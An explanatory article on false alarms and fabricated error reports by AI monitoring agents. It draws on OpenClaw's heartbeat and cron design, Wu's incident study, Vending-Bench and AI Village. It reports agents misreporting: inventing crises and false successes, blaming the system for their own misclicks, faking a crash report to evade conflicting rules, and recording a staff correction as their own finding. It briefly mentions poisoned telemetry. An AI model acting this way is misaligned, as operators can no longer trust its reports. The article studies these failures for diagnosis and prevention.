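# False alarms and fabricated error reports by AI agents during routine monitoring

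## What counts as a false alarm, and how scheduled checks work

A false alarm is a report of a failure that does not exist. Ordinary monitoring software can raise one when an engineer sets a threshold too low. People now also use AI agents, which are programs built on language models, for some of this monitoring. A timer starts the agent, which looks through an inbox or a server's logs and messages its owner if something seems wrong. Agents also raise false alarms, but unlike a badly set threshold, they can produce a fluent, specific account of an error that appears in no log.

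### Agents, harnesses and contexts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out its written requests to read a file, run a command or send an email, and returns the results as text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing and attacking live agents, defines an agent as an entity that runs on a language model and can plan and act towards goals "over multiple iterations". For monitoring, it also matters that the agent gets little or no human input between steps.

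The harness is the software around the model that schedules runs, assembles what the model reads, executes the tool calls and delivers the messages. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that people run on their own machines, a program called the Gateway does most of this. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the scheduler also runs in the Gateway, outside the model. So a scheduled check starts when the Gateway sends the agent some text to answer, not when the agent notices that half an hour has passed.

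The context is all the text that the model reads before it writes its next output, such as instructions, earlier conversation, and the results of tool calls. On every turn, OpenClaw adds plain-text files from the agent's folder that contain its operating rules, persona, and notes on its tools and user. In the set-up that Shapira and colleagues studied, the agent could rewrite all of these files, so text it wrote on Monday might guide a check on Friday.

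System state is the actual condition of the files, jobs, permissions and services that the agent uses or watches. The model can see it only through the context, where a tool result shows how things stood at the moment of the call. The context may also contain an old alert for a fault that someone has since repaired, or a test message without a label. Polluted context is context that holds stale, mislabelled or stray text that the model takes for current information. An alarm is a statement about the system state that the model composes from the context, so it can be wrong wherever the two differ.

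### One heartbeat, from timer to message

A scheduled check is a run started by a timer instead of a person. OpenClaw's best-known scheduled check is the heartbeat. According to the *Heartbeat* page of OpenClaw's documentation, it worked as follows in July 2026, before the project rebuilt it.

1. The timer fired, by default every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. If the agent was busy with other work, the Gateway put the check off.
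2. The Gateway sent the model a fixed prompt in the place where a user's message would go. The prompt told the model to read HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist in the agent's folder, to follow it strictly, and to leave alone any old tasks from earlier chats. It ended: "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK."
3. The model worked through the checklist, with tool calls where it needed them. A typical item asked for a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent.
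4. The model wrote a reply, and the Gateway sorted it. If the token HEARTBEAT_OK stood at the start or the end, the Gateway removed the token and dropped the reply, provided that no more than 300 characters remained. Any other reply counted as an alert and went to the user.

The last step sorted replies by form alone, so it sent "everything looks fine" as an alert if the token was missing and dropped a real two-sentence warning if it ended with the token. The model could avoid this by calling a special tool with a field for whether to notify the user. That field overrode the text.

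By default, the destination for alerts was "none", so the check ran but no message left the system until the owner chose a channel. The check also ran if the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, did not exist, and the model then decided what to do. If the file existed but held only headings and blank lines, the Gateway skipped the run to save money.

### Cron jobs and isolated sessions

OpenClaw's other kind of scheduled run is the cron job, named after the Unix program that starts jobs at set times. Cron jobs suit tasks with a fixed hour, such as a briefing at seven each morning. For false alarms, though, the timing of a run matters less than the conversation history that comes with it. A heartbeat ran by default in the agent's main session, the same long conversation in which the owner chats with it. Cron jobs could run in a fresh session, isolated from the main one. OpenClaw estimated that a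 full history in the main session came to about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run in a fresh session.

Isolation removes last week's alerts from the model's context, but it also removes useful information, such as the owner's remark yesterday that the mail server would be down for repairs. In Hermes, another agent framework, every cron job starts without memory of the chat, and Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* advises users to put everything the agent needs into the prompt. Even when the conversation is new, the system being checked can contain unfinished work. Local scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run by default on the working folder as it is, including uncommitted changes. A check that starts while somebody is editing may find that a program doesn't run only because the edit is unfinished.

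A cron job can also carry over history from earlier runs. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used cron jobs to start thirteen OpenClaw agents about 400 times each in one week, with an instruction to check their heartbeat file. Each agent kept one persistent session through all of those runs, and when a session filled up, the harness compressed the older part into a summary. Anyone who investigates an alarm therefore has to find out what history was in the model's context, even if the check ran as a cron job.

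OpenClaw has since merged the two mechanisms. According to its *v2026.8.1* release notes, heartbeats moved into the general scheduler, now named Automations, and the software stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md at run time. For a while the heartbeat remained a built-in job in the main session, as OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* describes. By December 2026 it had no separate mechanism. In OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, a periodic check is an ordinary job that the owner can edit or delete. The sample monitor there runs every 30 minutes in an isolated session, with an instruction to report changes that need attention and otherwise reply NO_REPLY, which replaces the earlier token but still leaves the model to decide whether to use it.

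### Silence, speech and the four outcomes

The model makes that choice on every run that reaches it, which at the heartbeat's old default pace was 48 times a day. On a healthy system silence is right each time, so even an agent that rarely makes mistakes has many chances to send a false alarm. The owner normally sees only the mistakes, because correct silences don't appear in the chat. OpenClaw's chat history hid the heartbeat prompts and the bare HEARTBEAT_OK replies, although the underlying transcript could still contain them.

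Silence is also the harder of the two to interpret. It may mean that all is well, that the model overlooked a fault, that the harness dropped a short warning along with the token, that the alert had no destination, or that the check never ran. Shapira and colleagues found that cron jobs frequently failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February 2026, and people had to notice the failure and restart the job or trigger the check by hand.

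Newer versions of OpenClaw record separately whether a job ran and whether its result arrived. The harness also sends its own notice when a job keeps failing, by default after two failures in a row. Ordinary code, not the model, writes these notices, but it can have bugs too, and the OpenClaw release notes list a fix for false cron failures that appeared while the system was busy. An operator may therefore see failure messages from both the harness and the model in the same chat. Only false messages from the model count as false alarms by an agent.

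Two facts settle the outcome of a check: whether a failure exists, and whether the agent reports it.

| | Agent reports a failure | Agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure exists** | Correct alarm | Missed failure |
| **No failure exists** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Two measures come out of this table, and they answer different questions. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on a healthy system that produce an alarm, so it uses the bottom row:

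false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

Alarm precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real failure, so it uses the left-hand column:

alarm precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

An agent with a low false-alarm rate can still have poor precision, because precision also depends on how often real failures occur. An operator who follows up every alarm can calculate precision from the messages alone, but the false-alarm rate also requires a count of silent runs, which the chat does not show. Researchers can measure the rate more cleanly with a no-fault control, a test on a system they know is healthy, so that every alarm is false. Neither measure penalises missed failures, so an agent that never reports anything has a false-alarm rate of zero.

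The table leaves out one kind of wrong report, the false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system state shows that it did not. Shapira and colleagues saw several, including one in which an agent reported deleting confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible. A false success raises no alarm, but like a false alarm, it gives the operator a message that does not match the system.

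### Misreading, invention and misattribution

People often use "hallucinating an error" to describe any of three different mistakes by an agent. A made-up example helps distinguish them. A company's server copies a database to a second disk at 2 a.m. every day. At 7 a.m., a timer starts an agent instructed to check the backup and report any failure. Last night's backup worked, so the agent should report nothing.

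Suppose a backup log records a connection time-out and, a few lines later, a successful retry and a complete copy. If the agent reports that the backup failed because of the time-out, it has misread real evidence. Anyone who opens the log can find the time-out and see the mistake by reading on.

A fabricated error report is a false alarm that cites a bug, log entry or event that does not exist. For example, an agent might report that a backup stopped at 2:14 because the disk was full, when the log shows no errors and the disk has plenty of room.

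Or suppose the agent looks for the log in "backup" when the folder is named "backups". The system returns an error saying that no such file exists, and the agent reports that the backup job has stopped writing its log. This is misattribution, because the agent blames the system for a problem that its own mistake caused. The error message is real this time, and quoting it makes the report more convincing.

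An operator can tell the misreading from the invention by checking the log, but needs a record of the commands the agent ran to detect the misattribution. Misattribution is also hard to count. The backup job is healthy, so the report is a false alarm about the backup, but a scorer who checked only whether some command had failed would mark it correct.

Old text in an agent's context can make a misreading look like a fabrication. Suppose the disk filled up last Tuesday and someone cleared it the same day, but the alert is still in the main session's history. This morning the agent reports a full disk. Today's log has no such entry, so an operator who has only the message and the log would think the agent made it up. An operator who also had the context would find the old alert and see that the agent had misread real evidence from the wrong day. Operators therefore need the full context of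 the run to be confident that a report was fabricated, and many will not have kept it.

### What "unprompted" means, and four views of the cause

A false alarm is unprompted when no person has asked about a fault. This excludes chats in which a worried user asks whether the backup is broken and the model goes along with the suggestion. The agent always has a standing instruction, delivered by the timer with every run, to check whether anything needs attention. A checklist can be as narrow as a single log file or as broad as "anything urgent". OpenClaw's current advice is to name the sources or the checklist explicitly and to ask only for changes that need attention.

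Researchers and operators have offered four views of the problem. They are not rival camps, and several can be true of the same incident.

- The first view is that the harness feeds the model misleading material, such as an old alert or a mislabelled message, and the false alarm follows from what the model read.
- The second view is that the agent makes a mistake of its own, such as a wrong path or a bad command, and blames the system for the result.
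- The third view is that the task pushes the agent to find a problem, since an instruction to watch for trouble, or to use heartbeats productively, favours speech over silence.
- The fourth view is that agents report too few problems and not too many, so that missed failures and false successes should worry an operator more than false alarms do.

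## First view: the surrounding software feeds the model misleading material

On this view, the software around the model causes false alarms. A program writes text to the wrong place or saves it without a label, and the model then produces a fluent account of whatever it receives. If so, operators can prevent many false alarms with ordinary software repairs, without waiting for a better model.

The most detailed evidence comes from Wei Wu, who built and runs a personal assistant on OpenClaw. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs and can use models from eight providers. In June 2026 Wu published a study of silent failures that traced the causes of 22 incidents from eight weeks of the assistant's operation. A silent failure is a fault whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. In most of the incidents the signal was lost. In four, which Wu calls "fail-plausible",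 the system turned a fault or an unlabelled piece of text into a plausible message and delivered it to the owner.

### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

The assistant runs a nightly job, named "dream", that looks for connections across about 290 saved notes. A model first reads the notes in pieces and picks out points of interest, which the job saves as "signals". A model then reads all the signals together and describes the themes that connect them.

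One of these write-ups was a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. There was no such crisis. Wu traced the report back link by link:

1. Some text copied from the web contained a stray Unicode surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and not valid on its own.
2. The code that packed the text into a request crashed when it reached the surrogate, so the request went out cut short.
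3. The program that passes requests on to the model provider rejected it with a 400 error, the standard web code for a malformed request.
4. The job's logging function recorded the error, but wrote it to the stream meant for results.
5. The script that ran this stage treated everything on that stream as signals and saved it. The cache filled with lines that began "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The model in the final stage received the cache, with an instruction to find signals that cut across fields. It wrote about trouble at Hugging Face, and the system sent the result to the owner as a routine digest.

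The fourth link depends on the Unix convention that a program writes its results to standard output and messages about how the run went to standard error. The two streams usually appear together in a terminal window, so a programmer who logs to the wrong one may not notice. But when one script captures the output of another, it normally takes only standard output. Wu's logging function wrote its diagnostics to standard output, and the calling script could not distinguish them from signals.

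Wu repaired this link with the shell code ">&2", which sends a line to standard error instead. Error messages from that function no longer entered the cache, so the final model could not mistake them for signals. The repair also covers errors unrelated to malformed characters. If Wu had only cleaned up the bad character, a later network time-out could still have filled the cache with error text. Wu therefore argues that operators should repair the flaw that spreads an error before the event that triggers it, because a design has a limited number of flaws but new triggers will keep arriving.

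Even with the redirect, the request would have failed, and the owner would have received a shorter digest, or none, with no explanation. Unless something reads standard error and raises an alert, the redirect replaces a false alarm with a failure that nobody notices. Wu's full fix therefore also included code to remove stray surrogates, a rule for handling encoding errors, and prompt instructions against making up explanations based on polluted input.

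The incident also doesn't fit neatly into the table of four outcomes. The job's own code had failed, but the agent reported a failure at an outside company instead, so the owner got a false alarm and a missed failure in one message. The cache showed that the model had received real error messages and invented a context for them, though anyone who read only the digest would have thought the whole report was invented.

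### An old alert in the chat history

In the second incident, a watchdog (a program that monitors other programs) followed the correct procedure by sending the owner a system alert. The harness also saved the alert in the chat history, where it looked like any other message from the assistant.

Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The model replied that it had "received the system alert follow-up task". It told the owner to open the Mac's settings and give cron Full Disk Access, which would let it read protected files. The owner had set no such task, and the model had no evidence that the permission was the problem.

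The harness had saved the alert in a way that made it appear to the model as something the assistant had said. Research on ordinary chats suggests that this matters. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models real conversations with the assistant's earlier replies either left in or cut down. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. With the earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call it context pollution when errors, inventions and habits of style pass from a model's earlier replies into later ones.

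*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the same idea as an inequality. Let U stand for everything the user has written so far, and A for the assistant's earlier replies. Then, on average over many conversations in which the user reveals the task bit by bit,

p(correct answer | U, A) < p(correct answer | U)

The model is less likely to answer correctly when it can see its own earlier replies. Those replies contain its interpretation of the task at the time. If that interpretation was wrong, it biases later answers towards the same mistake, even after the user has supplied the missing facts.

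An alert saved as an assistant message is a reply of this kind, except that the model never wrote it. The comparison has limits, since neither paper is about scheduled checks. Huang and colleagues also found that removing every earlier reply somewhat lowered answer quality in real conversations, because users sometimes refer back to what the assistant wrote.

Weeks after Wu's incident, a separate investigation into failed backups found that jobs started by cron did lack Full Disk Access, and that this had blocked the backups. The invented advice had pointed towards a real fault by luck. Wu still classes it as a fabrication because fabrication "is defined by absence of grounding". Someone counting false alarms could have marked the message correct if they compared it with the system state but did not check what the model had read.

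The two remaining fabrications were false good news. In one, the model call in a weekly review job failed, and a simple text filter took over and sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. The job's status file recorded that a model had written them, though no model had invented anything. In the other, an evening digest included a list of research papers close to the owner's project, with no label explaining why it was there. The model inferred that the project "must have shipped" and announced the release of an internal version to the public.

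Of the four fabrications, one was a false crisis, one was an invented repair task, and two were false reports of success. Polluted context does not in itself favour bad news. The model wrote about a crisis when the stray text in the "dream" cache was about errors, and about a launch when the stray text in the digest was about promising research. On this view, an agent raises false alarms when its inputs contain leftover alarms and errors. A monitoring agent is more exposed to these than most agents because it reads alerts and error logs all day.

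### When the monitor's own inputs are faulty

The "dream" job was meant to find insights, so a closer match to routine monitoring is the "observer" that Wu added later, a daily job in which a model reviews the previous day's messages for quality. It found real problems, including a fabrication by another job and two bugs in its own code, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut short. Wu traces this false alarm to the way the job sampled the text it passed to the model. If a script passes on only the first part of a long message without indicating that there is more, the model could mistake the cut in its excerpt for a cut in the original.

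Faulty inputs can also produce false reassurance. For 60 days the assistant could not write backups to an external disk, and macOS returned only a general "operation not permitted" error. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a loose connection. Wu also ran diagnostic tools to list open files, access rights and disk snapshots, but the macOS restriction that blocked the backups also blocked these tools. They returned nothing, and the diagnosis script recorded the result as "normal/empty". The operating system's log, which listed the denials, finally showed the cause.

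An empty result can mean that a tool found nothing or that it was not allowed to look. No model caused the confusion here, but any model that read the script's output would have been misled. An agent asked about the disk could have reported in good faith that all was normal. Wu's tools now capture standard error separately and mark a blocked read as "sandbox_denied".

Error messages can also lose information before they reach the reader. When an evening digest failed two days running, the owner received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a code that means one server got an invalid response from another. Daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota. The provider's response gave this reason, but three programs relayed it in turn, and each dropped some of the detail. A person who gets such a message has to guess why something failed. In an agent system the next reader is often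 a model, and Wu notes that an error stripped down like this is one step away from becoming material for a fabrication.

An agent can also alter its own instructions by mistake. After dealing with an alert, Wu's agent saved "task complete" notes in a file it named HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw uses that name for its heartbeat checklist, so the file switched on the heartbeat instructions. The model then answered everything the owner wrote with the heartbeat's "nothing to report" token. The Gateway removed the token as designed, so the owner received no replies for 13 hours. If the agent had then reported a broken messaging channel, it would have been blaming the system for its own mistake, which is the subject of the second view.

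### Cleaning what the model reads

Of Wu's remedies, redirecting error text acts earliest between the fault and the message, because it keeps diagnostics out of the data. Wu made it a general rule for the project and wrote a scanner that searches all the code for violations. The published version of Wu's checking tool, *openclaw-ontology-engine*, includes scanners for log messages that leak into standard output. Automatic enforcement matters because people forget. Wu once fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool left out the same line in eight others.

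The remedy for old alerts is to remove them from the chat history before the model reads it. Every program that produces an alert now tags it, and a proxy between the harness and the model removes the tagged alerts. The owner still sees them. The drawback is that if the owner asks "what was that alert about?", the model won't have seen the alert, though it may be able to look it up elsewhere.

Other researchers have proposed ways to keep old results and prevent the model from taking them as current. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) suggests that the harness should record which file or database record each tool result came from, and update the copy in the context when the source changes. A monitoring agent's "disk full" reading would then change once someone had cleared the disk. This works only if the harness is notified of the change, and it cannot update text with no recorded source,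 such as the error lines in Wu's cache.

A simpler method is to replace old tool results with a placeholder after a fixed number of steps. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tests this with search agents. Its masking rule keeps failed tool calls, such as network errors, so that the agent can learn from them. This exemption is sensible during a search, but it could do harm in a monitoring session that runs for days, because the context would lose old healthy readings and keep every old error.

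Labels leave the text in place and add its source or age. Wu's system now labels each source with a credibility rating on a five-step scale when the source enters a prompt. Two other studies suggest that labels help, though only in part. *TRAP* (2026), a security test, gave an agent a tool result left over from earlier work. When the result was very old, the agent wrongly acted on it in all ten trials if its age was hidden and in six of ten if its age was shown. Showing the age made no difference for fresh or moderately old results. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, found that the harm done by outdated and contradictory records depended partly on their order in the prompt and on whether the prompt showed the year.

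Labels are also less useful when the text they are attached to is inaccurate, and outsiders can plant misleading telemetry. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, demonstrated this attack on agents that manage computer systems.

The last remedy is a set of prompt rules, which Wu describes as the final layer of defence, insufficient on its own. Nine jobs that call a model share one module of these rules, which has six levels of strictness. At the lowest level, the model must never invent facts. The highest bans exact phrases from past incidents, including the wording of the false release announcement. Some levels also require the model to mark each claim that links two fields as strong or weak evidence.

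After Wu introduced these defences, the patterns they targeted fell by 53–92% in the job that had produced the fabrications. These patterns were long chains of cause and effect, and claims that one thing must follow from another, typically introduced by "therefore". Over the same period, claims with an evidence tag rose from zero to about nine a day.

These figures show that the model followed the new writing rules, which models do not always do, but they don't measure false alarms. A digest can report a crisis that never happened in one plain sentence without a "therefore", and a true explanation can need several steps. To find out whether false reports became rarer, someone would have to check claims made before and after the change against the facts. Introducing the remedies one at a time would also help, because cleaner inputs and stricter prompts may both have contributed to the fall.

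A further limit is that cleaning the context, as Wu practises it, has a poor record of catching new errors, though it is good at preventing repeats. Wu audited the first 15 incidents and found that the automatic checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them beforehand. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 cases.

### Where the view runs out

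Wu acknowledges the study's weaknesses. It covers one system on one operating system. Its two operators, Wu and Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, classified the incidents themselves, and no outsider checked their judgements. Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. Wu has published the reports and the code, so others can check the counts, but that does not settle whether each incident was classified correctly.

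It is also unclear how long the system had been running. The study dates its continuous operation from March 2026. Wu published a series of posts about the same system that spring, including *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026), and wrote in one from early April that it had been in production for 12 months. The discrepancy doesn't affect the account of any single incident, but it makes it harder to judge how long the system ran without trouble.

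The incidents are also a selected group, because they include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. In about 70% of cases, the person noticed something odd while reading the assistant's messages, so the study may have missed more convincing fabrications. The study doesn't count the runs in which stray text reached a model and did no harm, so it can show that polluted context leads to false reports but not how often.

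The polluted input explains only part of what happened. Without the error text, the model would have had no 400 errors to build a story on, so in that sense the harness caused the false crisis. But the lines in the cache were labelled as HTTP errors in plain English. A careful human analyst who received a folder of them instead of research notes would have sent it back. The model failed to report that they were error messages, not signals, though it could have.

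Wu argues that models complete patterns, and that the most likely story to accompany a page of error codes is trouble at a technology platform. Experiments support the idea that agents often fail to question bad data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers made agents' tools return faulty results. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times then fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%. Agents that repeated it at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7%. The paper calls the underlying mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it sees it and bases its answer on that data.

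The same experiments found that partial data led to fabrication while outright refusals did not. This seems to count against Wu's account, because "HTTP Error 400" looks like a refusal, but the way the error arrived may explain the difference. An agent that makes a call and gets an error can see that its own request failed, and it can try again. The model in the "dream" job had made no call. It received the errors second-hand, in a cache that was supposed to contain findings, with an instruction to find themes in them. The harness had removed the clues that help an agent recognise a failure. This explanation fits both sets of evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. Experiments that hold the harness fixed while changing the model would better show how much of the fault lies with each.

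Other fabrications have no visible source in the context. *Tokengeist* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's words back to the text that prompted them, separates these "unsupported inventions" from stale-context errors, which do have a source, such as an old value that the user has since corrected. When a fabrication is an unsupported invention, no earlier message supports what the model wrote, so there is no misleading text to find and remove.

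Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, describe a case that appears to fit this view. When a user threatened a banking agent they were testing, built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the agent replied with what looked like a Python crash report with memory addresses, although no crash had occurred. According to the researchers, the agent's rules conflicted, so no permitted reply could satisfy all of them, and the agent invented an outside obstacle. Separating output streams or removing old alerts would not have prevented the false report, because there was no stray error text for the model to misread. A defender of the first view could correctly point out that the operator wrote the rules and that they were part of the context too, but counting them as misleading material stretches the view a long way.

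## Second view: the model blames its own mistakes on the system

On this view, a false alarm starts with the agent's own mistake. The agent clicks beside a button, or looks for a delivery that has not arrived yet, and then reports that the system is broken. Such mistakes produce error messages even when the inputs contain no stray error text, so cleaner inputs would not have prevented the false report.

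### From a wrong folder to a lasting belief

In the made-up backup check, the agent looked in the wrong folder, got an unexpected error and blamed the backup job. If the agent also keeps a memory file, that mistake can cause false alarms for days. It saves the note "backup job broken since Monday" without recording the command it ran or any doubt about its explanation. It then uses that note to interpret later events, so when Tuesday's copy takes ten minutes longer than usual, it reports that the fault is getting worse.

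From then on, the note does the same harm as an old alert in the chat history, but the agent wrote it, so an operator who cleaned only the text the harness supplies would leave it in place.

### The vending machine and the FBI

The best-known early case comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses.

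The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock from suppliers by email and gave instructions to a second AI agent, called a sub-agent, that stood in for a human worker. The sub-agent could fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each morning the main agent received a list of sales and any new email. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row.

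The most common failure began with a small mistake about time. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were already in storage, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent returned an error because there was nothing to put in. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have waited for the arrival email or checked again later.

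In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the agent did neither. It also got a rule wrong, believing that the business ended after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the fee. It looked for a vending machine support team, which did not exist, and then emailed an imaginary "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. When nobody solved the problem, it announced that the business was closing "due to complete system failure".

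The notice had no effect on the simulation, which kept deducting the $2 fee from the account. The agent first reported "unauthorized" charges. It then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" and a compromised vending machine. The emails were part of the simulation. Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the harness sent a fixed reminder to continue the mission. The model answered that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. Later replies imitated entries in a federal crime database and cited the US computer fraud statute. The run ended after about 18 simulated days.

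One of those invented entries listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still "under attack." The figures add up because twelve daily fees taken from $500 leave $476. Anyone who checked only the sums would have found the report accurate, but the fees were real charges and no theft had occurred.

Other models made the same mistake about delivery but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. In another Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent, which had not worked out how to stock the machine, blamed the poor sales on the location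 and began looking into permits for a new one.

### Context length, recovery and newer models

Backlund and Petersson tested whether these breakdowns happened because the models lost track as their history grew longer. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. In tests of GPT-4o mini with different window sizes, the agents with more memory did worse.

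Nine averages of five runs each are weak evidence, but they count against length as the whole explanation. The content of the context window could still be a cause. Once an agent has sent twenty emergency emails, those emails make up much of what it reads before it writes the next one, so a short history can mislead it as much as a long one.

Agents rarely recovered. One that did, running Gemini 2.0 Flash, announced early on that the business had failed and then did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It begged for something to do and later began to narrate its situation as a story. More than 800 messages after giving up, it reread a delivery email and noticed for the first time that the email had arrived after its attempt to fill the machine. It then sent the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

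These models are several generations old. Andon Labs has since built Vending-Bench 2, which Epoch AI describes as simulating a full year with delayed or failed deliveries, adversarial suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, starting with the same $500, finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. The best results were still rising from month to month in a chart that Andon Labs showed at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026). Collapse in the first few weeks can no longer be the usual outcome for the best models.

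Profit is a poor measure of misattribution, though. An agent could wrongly accuse a supplier of theft and still finish the year with a large profit. The conference chart also leaves out models that made no profit. In the new version some deliveries really do fail, so some complaints about missing goods are correct. Someone would have to read the transcripts and compare each accusation with what happened in the simulation. Better evidence on newer models comes from a setting where staff and spectators do read what the agents write.

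### Twenty-six "bugs"

In AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, models from several companies pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and all the agents share a group chat. Most use the computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and clicking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025 and soon began to report faults.

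That summer the agents competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that a "Publish" button did not respond, that a paint program opened whenever it tried to continue, and that its files, terminal and browser had failed one after another. In July it published a plea for help as a "trapped" AI. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* reproduces the text, in which Gemini blames "a fundamentally broken environment". A staff member found that Gemini had been misusing the tool that locates buttons on the screen, so it had been clicking in the wrong places. Gemini later gave its own account in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The editors added a note that most of the "bugs" were its own misclicks and fields it had filled in wrongly, although its terminal had had one real fault.

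The fullest account of what followed is in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz. They have watched the project for many hours but are not affiliated with it, and they call their essay "far from a rigorous or scientific document". They write that Gemini 2.5 Pro once led the other agents in a week of debugging that "documented" 26 bugs, and that the project's director stepped in to explain that the problems were mainly user error. They do not list the bugs or say when that week was.

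AI Digest's own pages support the pattern but don't give the number. According to its *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), agents that were supposed to be writing blogs that November spent nine days trying to repair an automated job on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. The job kept failing partly because o3, an OpenAI model, had been editing a file in a duplicate folder, so its repairs never reached the real code. Kozobarich and Horwitz may mean a different week, because another observer's post from the time, *The Best Lack All Conviction*, describes the agents as following o3.

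While working on the same goal, the agents noticed they were seeing different versions of the code, and called this "Schrödinger's Repository". Git, which tracks the code, keeps a separate copy on each computer, and these copies normally differ until someone synchronises them. Yet AI Digest's model-written summary, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, presents the "divergent realities" as a discovery. A false bug report can evidently enter the project's history and remain there after it is gone from the agent's own memory.

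The evidence from December is stronger. In the week covered by AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro compiled an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". On 9 December the director, Adam Binksmith, told the agents that unexpected behaviour came from a wrong input "in the vast majority of cases", and that the two Gemini models were particularly prone to mistaking their own errors for system faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that its "systemic failures" were likely its own user errors. According to AI Digest, Binksmith had already asked the agents two months earlier to stop reporting their own mistakes as bugs.

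Kozobarich and Horwitz also describe a stranger episode, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a nonexistent chat icon on its toolbar. When it clicked where it thought the icon was, the calculator opened, and the agent reported a "chat-to-calculator bug". It then reported receiving messages through the imaginary chat window, while using the real chat to tell the others that it could not reach them. The calculator did open, but the agent had imagined the icon and the messages, and it blamed the computer for its own click.

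### How the belief lasts and spreads

A Village agent starts each session by reading a memory file that it wrote itself. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, explains that the agent chooses what to add to the file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it becomes too long. Within a session, an agent that notices a contradiction can often check its log of actions. But after several summaries only the conclusion is left, and the agent starts the next session treating that conclusion as fact.

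According to Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on the project, Gemini 2.5 Pro logged repeated interface errors in its memory during the merchandise contest, which led it to expect that the next misclick was a system bug too. But Tekofsky acknowledges in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory. A fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have developed the habit, so the Village's results can't show whether it came from the model or from that copy's history.

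An agent that accepts a correction may also record it inaccurately in memory. When Binksmith told Gemini 3 Pro that it was mistaking its own errors for bugs, the agent sensibly asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce them. The volunteer's test did not reproduce the bugs, and the evidence pointed to operator error. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, the agent then recorded in memory that it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing, and left Binksmith out. In AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, another summary written by a model, the agent immediately retracted everything and apologised to the team. The agent changed its mind in both accounts, which may differ because it could apologise in the chat without recording the apology in memory. An agent that remembers debunking the bugs itself has less reason to check its next bug report than one that remembers being corrected by staff.

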